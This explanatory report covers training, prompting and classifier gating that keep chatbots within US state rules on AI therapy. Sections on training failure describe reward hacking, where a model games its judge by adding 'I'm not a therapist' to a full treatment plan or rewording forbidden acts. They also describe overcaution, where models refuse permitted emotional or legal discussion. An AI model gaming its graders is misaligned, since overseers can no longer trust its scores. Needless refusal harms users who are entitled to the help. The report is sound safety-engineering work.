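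### Reasoning over the written rule

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. As Pathmanathan and Huang describe the method, a model first receives a request with the relevant policy and writes out reasoning that applies the policy. The developer then trains the model on that reasoning with the policy removed, so it learns to reason the same way from the request alone. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports that the method makes models follow guidelines more closely and refuse less often without good reason. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* reports that reasoning models trained this way apply safety guidelines more consistently.

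For a local rule, the developer should leave the policy in the prompt during both training and use instead of removing it. Suppose the man who dreads his Monday meetings is in Illinois and asks how to work up to speaking in them. The model should recognize that ranking the situations he fears is a tailored technique, look up the Illinois default for tailored techniques, and offer a standard exercise instead. If the developer later changes the default, the same reasoning should lead to a different reply without retraining.

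A model can get some of the benefit without training. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models about 20 written rules for each of five settings, including health education. The model reasons first about the rules for a helpful answer, then about the safety rules, and finally checks its work against the full list. This method raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 51.03% to 62.92%.

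GPT-5-chat scored highest in that study, at 82.14%, which the researchers largely attribute to a training method called safe completions. OpenAI says the method aims to make the model as helpful as possible within safety limits, which may mean giving a partial or high-level answer. The Illinois reply at turn 20 is an example. The percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a bad reply, because the models are now old and the researchers disguised many of the requests as attackers might.

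### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge cases under the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. The researchers broke each law into chains running from a general provision down to a specific clause. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then wrote one prohibited and one permitted case from each chain, with parties, facts and arguments. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half for training and half for testing.

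The small model first imitated DeepSeek's worked reasoning. It then went through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which it wrote five answers to each case and a program scored them:

reward = *F* × (*V* + 1/9)

*F* is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise, and *V* is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct, properly formatted answer gets about 1.11, a wrong one in the right format gets 0.11, and a badly formatted one gets nothing. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

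advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose all five answers are properly formatted and two are correct. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. For each token it maximises

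min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β*D*

where *A* is the advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference version. The clip removes the incentive to change a probability too far in one update, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. If all five answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that case about which verdict is right.

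| Stage | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.41% | 65.42% |
| After imitation | 63.66% | 75.69% |
| After GRPO | 66.86% | 77.27% |

The finished model, Compliance Reasoner, gained 10.45 percentage points on the AI Act and 11.85 on the GDPR. More than two thirds of each gain came from imitation, before GRPO began. The model still gets a third of its AI Act verdicts wrong, which is a poor result because guessing would get only about half wrong.

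Some of the labels may also be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases, but its verdicts matched the labels on only 59.03% of the AI Act test cases. Either judging the cases is much harder than writing them, or some are mislabeled. Three doctoral students rated a sample highly for its fit with the law, but this is a weaker check than judging each case without seeing its label.

These cases are still easier than the Chicago conversation. Each one presents all the facts at once, and the model gives a single verdict on somebody else's conduct. In a conversation, the facts arrive over twenty turns, and the model's own reply may be the violation. The model also has to say something useful to an unhappy person, so it can't just answer "prohibited". A program can check a one-word verdict, but scoring a supportive reply requires a judge model that applies the operational policy.

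### Training on conversations that drift

A developer could extend these methods to long conversations by starting with imitation and preference training on flip pairs and control pairs, then using reinforcement learning on whole conversations with simulated users. None of these studies tested that combination.

Many of these conversations should start near the line. If the model handles turn 3 correctly every time, all five replies in a GRPO group get the same score and the computing time is wasted. Saving conversations at turn 14 or 19 and having the model write five replies from there is more efficient. Some should start after the model has crossed the line, or after the user has moved from a state that allowed the earlier replies. Anthropic runs a similar test, checking whether its Claude models can recover in real conversations that have already drifted. The training also needs complete,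 uneventful conversations, or the model may learn to treat every conversation about sleep as if it were leading to a diagnosis.

The simulated users should behave like ordinary people. Cheng and colleagues' simulated patients all pushed towards a breach, which is useful in a test, but a model trained only on such users could learn to treat everyone with suspicion. Some users should take the advice about coffee and leave. Others should change the subject, accept a refusal without complaint, or ask for a treatment plan without knowing that a law restricts it. In some conversations, the applicable rule should change at turn 12. The developer should also use different models as the user and the judge.

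A judge should score every turn as well as the finished conversation. Suppose only the sixteenth of twenty replies crosses the line. If the only score comes at the end, the penalty falls on all twenty replies, including fifteen acceptable, sympathetic ones, and the model may learn to offer less sympathy. Scoring single turns avoids this but would miss the violation in the case of the woman in Springfield, whose eight evenings of exercises amounted to treatment only when taken together.

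### A reward with two costs

A simple reward for a whole conversation is

reward = −Σ(*C* × *x* + *R* × *o*) − *S* × *y*

The sum runs over all the turns. For each reply, *x* is the judge's estimate of the probability that it is a crossing, and *o* is the share of permitted help that it withholds. *y* is 1 if the session-level check classifies the replies taken together as treatment, and 0 otherwise. The weights *C*, *R* and *S* set the penalty for each failure, and a perfect conversation scores 0. Summing over turns is better than averaging because an average would reduce the penalty for a crossing in a longer conversation.

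At turn 15 the user in Chicago asks whether what she has described sounds like depression. The table compares three possible replies, with invented probabilities and *R* set to 1.

| Reply | *x* | *o* | Score if *C* = 2 | Score if *C* = 4 | Score if *C* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through her own symptoms against doctors' criteria, without a verdict | 0.15 | 0 | **−0.30** | −0.60 | −6.00 |
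| Explains in general how doctors recognise depression and suggests seeing one | 0.02 | 0.4 | −0.44 | **−0.48** | −1.20 |
| Declines to discuss mental health | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | **−1.00** |

The detailed reply scores best when *C* is below about 3.1, the general explanation when *C* is between about 3.1 and 30, and the refusal when *C* is above 30. The developer therefore does not need an exact figure for how much worse it is to cross the line than to be needlessly cautious. If the rule permits all three replies, *x* is 0 for each of them and the detailed reply scores best for any *C*.

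The scores that researchers use to compare models are more lenient. CoSA gives +1 for a fully helpful, allowed reply, −1 for an equally helpful, forbidden one and 0 for a refusal, so trying to help scores better on average than refusing unless the chance of a forbidden reply exceeds 50%. Zhang, Li and colleagues give 0 to a reply that breaks any safety rule and between 0.3 and 1 to any other. On their scale, an attempt that would otherwise earn full marks scores better on average than an unhelpful refusal, which gets 0.3, until the risk of a violation reaches 70%. A developer that faces a penalty for each violation would want a much lower threshold.

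### How the training can go wrong

A model trained with too high a *C* may refuse to discuss anything emotional. Its crossing rate would be low, so the developer has to track withheld help separately, especially on control pairs. A model can also refuse even when the rule permits the reply. In one CoSA example, a config for a public prosecutor allowed discussion of bias in how an offender chose victims, but the standard Llama model still declined to suggest why the targets were all male college students of color.

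The model may also learn to avoid certain words while performing the same act. For example, it might replace "treatment plan" with "gentle eight-week journey" but keep the same weekly targets. A judge that looks for particular words would reward this. Developers should instead instruct the judge to identify which of the nine acts the reply performs, and test it on both disguised plans and harmless sentences such as "I can't diagnose depression".

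The model may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the judge tends to pass any reply that ends with "I'm not a therapist", the model may add that sentence to a full treatment plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Developers can search for such reasoning, but a model can learn to exploit a judge through rewards without writing about it. A better safeguard is to have lawyers and clinicians periodically label a fresh sample of replies. If the judge's scores rise and theirs do not, the developer should stop training and repair the judge.

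Finally, the model may memorise that Illinois forbids treatment plans and ignore the rule in its prompt. Nobody would notice until Illinois changed its law or a new state passed one. To prevent this, some training examples can pair real state names with invented rules, such as a rule that Illinois allows treatment plans but forbids breathing exercises. The developer should also reserve several rules for testing only.

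Evidence on unfamiliar rules is moderately encouraging. CoSA's training left out configs about weapons, drugs and sexual content, and on these the trained model's score fell from 0.408 to 0.293. The score of the untrained model given five examples fell by a slightly larger proportion, from 0.217 to 0.141, so the new requests were probably harder regardless of training. Pathmanathan and Huang trained their system on examples with a single policy switched off, and it still responded correctly when they switched off two. Both results concern content categories, such as privacy violations and misinformation, that are easier to tell apart than a standard exercise and a tailored technique.

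### What the laboratories report

None of these studies trained a chatbot on a US state's therapy rules, and the companies do not report doing so in the posts and system cards cited below. The figures in those documents measure safety in sensitive conversations against the companies' own criteria, which are mainly clinical.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | GPT-5, August 2025: 27% | GPT-5, October 2025: 92% |
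| Suicide and self-harm | GPT-5, August 2025: 77% | GPT-5, October 2025: 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | GPT-5, August 2025: 50% | GPT-5, October 2025: 97% |
| Suicide and self-harm over several turns | Claude Opus 4.1: 56% | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% |

The GPT-5 figures are the shares of replies that met OpenAI's written guides to good and bad behaviour in tests built from difficult cases. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October, less than two months after the earlier version, so training can change such behaviour quickly. But the company wrote the guides, trained the model to meet them and ran the automated scoring. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies.

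In May 2026 OpenAI also reported progress on risks that emerge across separate conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, and it combined new training with the safety summaries, so the gain from training alone is unknown. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, so it has not simply become more cautious. OpenAI reports both improvements even where the danger lies in the context rather than in an explicit request. The comparison uses challenging requests from real use and from testers.

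Anthropic's multi-turn results are hard to compare over time. *Section 8*, an outside summary of one of its system cards, gives scores on suicide and self-harm of 86% for Claude Opus 4.5, 64% for the newer Opus 4.6 and 94% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had updated its graders to check for crisis referrals and for how the model presents its role, so the drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may come from stricter grading. A developer that makes its graders stricter should retest the old model before drawing conclusions about the new one.

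Gains in one model do not always carry over to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its own site and planned to correct the training in later releases. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5, with few needless refusals.

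Transluce, an outside research organisation, reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better than older ones to an obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly to less clear cases, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide.

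## Writing instructions that last the whole conversation

A model trained on flip pairs takes the local rule from its prompt. Whether it still declines to write the treatment plan at turn 20 depends on how the developer words that rule and how long the rule keeps influencing the replies.

### A prompt for Illinois and the lines that change for Utah

This invented system prompt applies the operational policy to the woman in Chicago:

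1. The user is in Illinois. Confidence: high, because her billing address and network lookup agree. Rule set: IL, version 3.
2. You may listen, sympathise, give general information about mental health, describe standard self-help exercises and help her find professional care.
3. Do not tell her which disorder she has, write or adjust a treatment plan, or promise continuing care. Instead of tailoring a technique to her, describe a standard exercise and let her adapt it.
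4. Never claim or imply that you are a therapist or hold a licence.
5. Borderline, allowed: she says her doctor has diagnosed depression. Use the word and explain the condition.
6. Borderline, forbidden: she sends her score on a depression questionnaire and asks what she has. Explain what the questionnaire measures, but do not name a condition as hers.
7. If she asks for something these lines forbid, tell her so in one plain sentence and give the closest help that line 2 allows. Keep talking with her.
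8. If she mentions suicide, ask about it directly and give her the 988 crisis line. No other line limits this.
9. She may change your tone, language and length. She may not change lines 1, 3 or 4. If she says she has moved, the system will decide whether to update line 1.

Three lines change for Utah. This version assumes that the developer has filed its safety policy with the state and tells every user about the AI before the first message.

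- Line 1: The user is in Utah. Confidence: high. Rule set: UT, version 2.
- Line 3: You may also tell her which disorder her symptoms suggest, write a treatment plan and tailor techniques to her. Tell her that you are an AI whenever she asks.
- Line 6: Borderline, forbidden: she asks you to stand in for her therapist while he is away. Offer help, but tell her that you cannot replace him.

If the user's state were uncertain, line 1 would also include an instruction to ask which state they are in before answering a request for a diagnosis or a plan. Line 9 applies when a user writes "I'm actually in Indiana" just after a refusal.

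The prompt contains one state's rules because long lists of rules work badly. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules to the prompt of an adventure game. The pass rates of all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even though no user message conflicted with the rules. Those models are old and newer ones may handle more rules, but a developer gains nothing by including the laws of states where the user isn't.

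### Whose instructions come first

Line 9 works only if the model ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, a ranking researchers call an instruction hierarchy. Models learn it in training, as Mu and colleagues point out, and no separate program enforces it. The version in OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) puts system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, then the output of tools such as web search. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and the developer message comes from whoever builds a product on it. A small company using OpenAI's model would therefore put the Illinois prompt in the developer message.

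Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. It starts with *B*₀, all possible replies. If *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer forbids diagnoses and the user asks for short replies. The model can follow both instructions, so it should. If the user also asks for a diagnosis, that request conflicts with the developer's instruction, and the model should follow the developer's. The model has to check each of the user's instructions separately, because if it treated them as a single set, the conflict over the diagnosis would also make it stop keeping its replies short.

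The provider's rules limit what a developer can permit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults. Anthropic generally ranks following its own guidelines above helping the businesses and people who use Claude. A developer can forbid diagnoses in Illinois, but the Utah version of line 3 works only as far as the provider allows.

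The five-level hierarchy in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a level for per-user configuration, ranked below the developer's prompt and above the user's messages, where a local rule would fit well. But companies train most models on fewer than five levels, and according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), it is unclear whether models can generalise to more. For now, the developer's prompt is the safer place for the rule.

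Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy by giving it simple high-priority instructions, such as to include the word "kiwi", while another model wrote conflicting lower-priority messages. A short program checked each reply, and reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the higher-priority instruction. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

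| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's message conflicts with the system message | 84% | 95% |
| User's message conflicts with the developer message | 83% | 95% |
| Developer message conflicts with the system message | 86% | 86% |
| Realistic prompts with handwritten user messages | 82% | 89% |
| Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones | 79% | 100% |
| Ordinary chat: wins against OpenAI's older o1 | 71% | 66% |

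The handwritten messages come from Mu and colleagues. They contain no technical tricks, so they are the closest to ordinary use. Even after training, the model failed on about one in nine of them. It also did slightly worse in ordinary chat, which could matter to someone who wants comfort.

### Why an instruction fades

A model gives every earlier token an attention weight when it chooses the next one, and the weights add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly, a 400-token system prompt would get half the total weight in a text of 800 tokens and 5% in a text of 8,000.

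Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found a different pattern in a small Llama 2 model. π stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Behaviour also drifted in a larger Llama 2 model. When two copies chatted under different system prompts, within eight turns the copy under test followed its own prompt less and had begun to adopt its partner's.

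The two declines could coincide without one causing the other, so the researchers tested for a causal link by replacing π with a larger value, π^*k*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt more closely but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that build on someone else's model don't have.

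Newer models keep following simple rules much longer. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on rules such as a $50 limit on product recommendations. Average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test that left out the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. These figures are rough, since the study's overall and per-category scores for the same models don't always match.

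The model usually still remembered the rule it had broken. Zhu and Yuan made a copy of each failed conversation and asked the model there to restate the rule, which it could do in 70 of 79 cases. Asking a model what its rules are therefore tells a developer little about whether it will follow them. Emotionally charged messages, which are common in conversations about mental health, also seem to matter. They preceded 71% of the failures to keep up an assigned persona.

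Weaker models' instruction-following declines faster over a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them open, over 50 turns, and accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% on average. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then declined more steeply. If a user crosses into Illinois at turn 12, the model may follow the new rule well at first but become less reliable more quickly than it did with the old one.

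Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off. They measured how far three older open models' word choices diverged from GPT-4.1's, and found that large divergences tended to shrink on the next turn. But random variation around any level would produce the same tendency, and the main synthetic test lasted only eight turns. Even if drift levels off, the chatbot may already be on the wrong side of the legal line by then.

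### Repeating the rule

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of reminders. In 1,200 conversations of 14 turns each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD. Judge models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models slipped out of character.

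Some conversations got a reminder after turns 4, 8 and 12, while others got one only when the ratings had moved by more than about 4.3 points. The table shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the later decline.

| Content of the reminder | Fixed schedule | Only after measured drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two general sentences | 22% | 27% |
| The full character description | 35% | 38% |
| A correction written for the current problem | Not tested | 87% |

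Waiting for drift before sending a reminder brought no clear overall advantage. It didn't save reminders either, since the triggered versions usually fired four or five times. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. The 87% probably overstates how well the tailored correction works, though, because the model that wrote it could see the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success. Waiting is also a problem for a legal line, because a reminder triggered by a crossing comes one reply too late. Session-level checks can trigger a reminder earlier.

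The effect also wore off quickly. Under the fixed schedule with the full description, the average score rose by 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 points across intervals without one, though the second figure includes the steep early decline. A developer who wants the Illinois rule to influence every reply should therefore attach it to every user message.

In Zhu and Yuan's tests, placing the current rule before each turn recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used about 13% more tokens. When they also checked each reply and allowed up to two retries, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance at turn 12 rose from 88% to 96%, with 27% more tokens.

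Reminders add more tokens if old copies stay in the conversation. Suppose the system adds a 150-token reminder at each of 20 turns. If it deletes each reminder after use, the model processes 3,000 extra tokens in total. If it keeps them all, the model processes every earlier copy again at each turn, and the total rises to 150 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 31,500.

A reminder can also make a model follow the wrong law. In another test by Zhu and Yuan, the user cancelled or changed a rule, but the reminder still contained the old one. The models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases, compared with 1 of 35 without any reminder. With an updated reminder, the number fell to zero. When a user's state changes, the system has to update the reminder before the next reply.

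None of these experiments measured how reminders affect the experience of a distressed user, who doesn't see them but may notice their effect on the replies. If "do not diagnose" is added to her message that mornings feel pointless, the model may answer with a disclaimer she has already read three times. A better reminder begins with what the model can offer and tells it to mention the limit only if she asks for something beyond it.

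### Summarising the history or starting again

When a conversation nears the context window's limit, many systems replace the older part with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted users' standing instructions into long histories and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In one experiment, a user told an AI agent not to delete emails without permission. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the summary, but it deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. Restating the instruction reduced that number to 13.

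The developer's rules are less likely to be lost when the conversation is summarised, because the system can send the system prompt again in full after every summary. A summary may omit what the user has revealed, such as her move to Chicago or a remark about suicide at turn 11. It may also record a task the chatbot drifted into as a goal. Summaries tend to keep unfinished tasks, so one could include "continue week two of her treatment plan" but omit the reason for stopping. Wang and colleagues had a small model keep users' instructions in a separate list, which preserved over 90% of them. A chatbot could keep a similar list of her location, any warning signs and the exercises it has already adjusted.

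Few supportive conversations will reach 100,000 tokens. The histories that Wang and colleagues built from ordinary chats took about 257 user messages to get there. Summaries matter more for a companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening.

Starting a new session removes the chatbot's earlier therapist-like replies along with everything else. None of these studies measured whether this helps a chatbot stay on the permitted side of a legal line. It is the harshest remedy for the user, who has to explain herself again to a chatbot that seemed to know her an hour ago. The recovery in *SEQUOR* after a new rule suggests that restating the rule can achieve much of the same effect without ending the conversation. If the developer starts a new session, it should carry over the warning signs and the record of exercises, or the woman in Springfield could begin a second course of treatment.

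### What a prompt can and cannot do

A developer can change a prompt on the day a law takes effect, whereas retraining takes longer. If Illinois's SB 316 passes and takes effect on 1 January 2027 as planned, the developer can have version 4 ready and switch to it at midnight, even in conversations already under way. Lawfare points out how rapidly companies can change these prompts and suggests that this speed has risks. A badly worded line reaches every user in the state at once, so the developer should run its flip pairs on the new version first and keep the old one ready.

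Better wording will not necessarily give the model better judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with prompts that ranged from vague to explicit. They separated two quantities:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. *d*′ measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. The average *c* was 0.302 for prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 for prompts that stressed answering. With *d*′ fixed at 2.4, lowering *c* by that much would raise refusals from 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. Clearer prompts also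 led to more refusals without reliably improving *d*′.

The study covered harmful requests in general, and its three most advanced models each answered only 28 to 30 of them. A local rule is partly different, because no model can tell an Illinois conversation from an Indiana one unless the prompt names the state. But within Illinois, the model still has to tell a standard exercise from a tailored one, and stricter wording may make it withhold both.

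A prompt also can't stop a reply that ignores it. Suppose a model follows the developer over the user 95% of the time, as GPT-5-Mini did after its extra training. Of the 10,000 Illinois users who ask for a treatment plan in the earlier example, 500 would still get one. That is more than the 312 crossings that location errors caused when the system asked users where they were if it was unsure.

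## Checking replies with classifiers

A classifier used as a gate can stop some of the forbidden replies that a chatbot writes despite its prompt. If it recognises 90% of them, it would stop 450 of the 500 treatment plans that Illinois users still got in the earlier example. It would not catch forbidden replies caused by location errors, because it would check them against the same wrong state's rules.

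Even the figure of 450 is optimistic if the chatbot and the gate tend to fail on the same replies. Such shared failures are especially likely if the gate is the same judge model that scored the chatbot during training.

### Where the gate sits and what it can do

| Position | What the gate checks | Useful actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The request, before the chatbot answers | Add a reminder, ask for the user's state, switch to a stricter model | A request is never a crossing |
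| Draft reply | The reply, with the messages before it | Allow, rewrite, have a stricter model answer | The user has to wait |
| Whole session | The conversation so far | Add a reminder, switch to a stricter model, refer to a person | It needs a record of earlier turns |

A classifier that checks the user's messages should prompt a reminder to the chatbot rather than block the user. If it detects that the woman in Chicago is asking for a diagnosis, the system can attach the Illinois reminder to that message and leave it off her questions about coffee.

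A classifier can stop a reply that crosses the legal line only if it checks the draft before the user reads it. Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the developer has to hold the text back until the check finishes. The classifier also needs the earlier messages as input. "Yes, that sounds right" is harmless by itself, but it is a diagnosis if the user has just asked whether she has depression.

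If the gate finds a problem, rewriting the draft usually preserves the most help, because the rewrite can remove the diagnosis and keep the sympathy. It must also keep any crisis line. A human reviewer can rarely answer within seconds, and many users would not expect a stranger to read what they wrote about suicide. Reviewers are more useful for checking a sample of flagged replies afterwards.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) recommends responses that become stricter as risk persists. The system first asks what the user intends, then adds steps such as confirmations, then switches to a more conservative model or prompt, and finally ends the session. Ending the session is a poor choice for a distressed user, who may still need a crisis referral.

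### Learning from examples or reading the rules

A trained classifier infers the rules from thousands of replies that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but if the law changes, the developer has to relabel examples and retrain it. A policy-reading classifier receives the written rules with each reply, so the developer can change its decisions by editing the rules.

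OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented a classifier in two sizes that anyone can download and modify. The classifier takes a policy along with a message, a reply or a whole chat, reasons in writing, and then outputs a label. It follows the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The general model from which OpenAI built the larger classifier scored 32.5%, so training a model to apply policies helped a good deal. However, OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples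 can still do better.

Few developers have that many labelled replies about therapy. The 200 borderline cases that lawyers and clinicians label to test their agreement are far too few to train a classifier, so it is more practical to start with one that reads the policy. A trained classifier makes more sense for rules that apply everywhere and rarely change, such as the ban on claiming to be a therapist, because its labelled examples stay valid.

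A developer can also train a classifier to identify the act a reply performs, such as a diagnosis, and have an ordinary program look it up in the state's column of the table of acts. If a change in Illinois law alters a marking, the developer can edit the table without retraining the classifier. Some states need extra labels. In Nevada, for example, the classifier would also have to label whether a tailored technique addresses a disorder.

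### Why the gate should load one state's rules

A result like 46.3% is less surprising than it looks, because small errors multiply. If a classifier is right about each policy 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it is right about all seven of a set of seven policies is

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

OpenAI did not state how many policies each item had. If errors on different policies are independent, a score of 46.3% could mean about 77% accuracy on each of three policies or 90% on each of seven. In practice, errors tend to cluster on difficult items, which makes the combined score higher than independence would predict.

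For sixteen states' rules, the same calculation gives 0.9^16, or about 19%. A gate for a Chicago user doesn't need to check replies against Nevada law, so the developer should load only the Illinois rules. OpenAI did not compare one policy with several on the same items, so this advice rests only on the arithmetic.

### Whether the gate follows the rules it receives

A policy-reading classifier may still rely on what it learned in training about risky content. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking content that broke one rule and deleting only that rule from the list, which made the content permissible. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons in writing did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. A classifier with this fault would block treatment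 plans in Indianapolis even though its rules allow them. DynaGuard-8B also lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers reordered the rules.

Classifiers can fail in the other direction too. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tested their own classifier on 2,000 examples with changing rules. When a rule change permitted content that the standard rules forbid, the classifier was right in 68% to 72% of cases, depending on how much it reasoned. When a new rule forbade content that the standard rules allow, it was right in only 54% to 57%. A treatment plan in Illinois is closer to the second case, because ordinary safety rules don't forbid it. The examples covered many subjects and were not drawn from supportive conversations, so accuracy on treatment plans could be quite different.

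Flip pairs reveal both faults. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used them in *PolicyShiftGuard* to test classifiers on images. For example, the same picture of a naked body might be acceptable under a medical education policy and forbidden under a family service's policy. The test has 2,000 items built from 265 images, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it judges the image correctly under both policies.

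| Model | Flip pairs correct |
|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% |

Random guessing would get both sides of a pair right about 25% of the time. Llama Guard 4 does far worse because it nearly always labels both sides the same way. Its ordinary accuracy score of 51.4% doesn't show this.

PolicyShiftGuard owes much of its lead to a training penalty that compares the two sides directly:

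penalty = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block | strict policy) − *s*(block | lenient policy)])

Here *s* is the model's score for blocking the image, and *m* is the gap the researchers want between its scores under the strict and lenient policies. If *m* is 2 and those scores are 3 and 2.5, the penalty is 1.5. It disappears once the gap reaches 2. Training the 7B model without this penalty lowered its average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. F1 combines recall, the share of violations that a classifier catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are right.

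Song and colleagues tested only single images with short, structured policies, and they say their work doesn't cover conversations or legal-style policies. Until someone runs the same test on chatbot replies, the 72.1% shows only that this kind of training can work.

### Accuracy against delay

Writing out its reasoning can help a classifier apply an unfamiliar rule, but the user has to wait while it does so. Three studies from 2026 try to reduce this delay. They use different tests and hardware, so their scores can be compared only within each study.

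| Study | Classifier and setting | Score | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SingGuard* | SingGuard, quick verdict | 72.0% accuracy | 0.43 s |
| | SingGuard, reasons when unsure | 73.8% accuracy | 0.67 s |
| | SingGuard, always reasons | 74.2% accuracy | 7.28 s |
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3 F1 | 2.64 s |
| | AdaGuard, reasons on hard policies | 90.3 F1 | 7.45 s |
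| | AdaGuard, always reasons | 89.7 F1 | 11.55 s |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5 F1 | 8.12 s |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0 F1 | 62.97 s |
| Li and colleagues | Latent Policy Guardrail | 84.5% accuracy | 0.75 s |
| | Qwen3-4B, always reasons | 71.1% accuracy | 8.38 s |

SingGuard's middle setting starts with a one-word verdict and checks how confident the model is in it. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, its confidence is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If the confidence is below a threshold the developer sets, the model then examines the rules one by one. This recovers most of the accuracy gained by full reasoning and adds only a quarter of a second on average.

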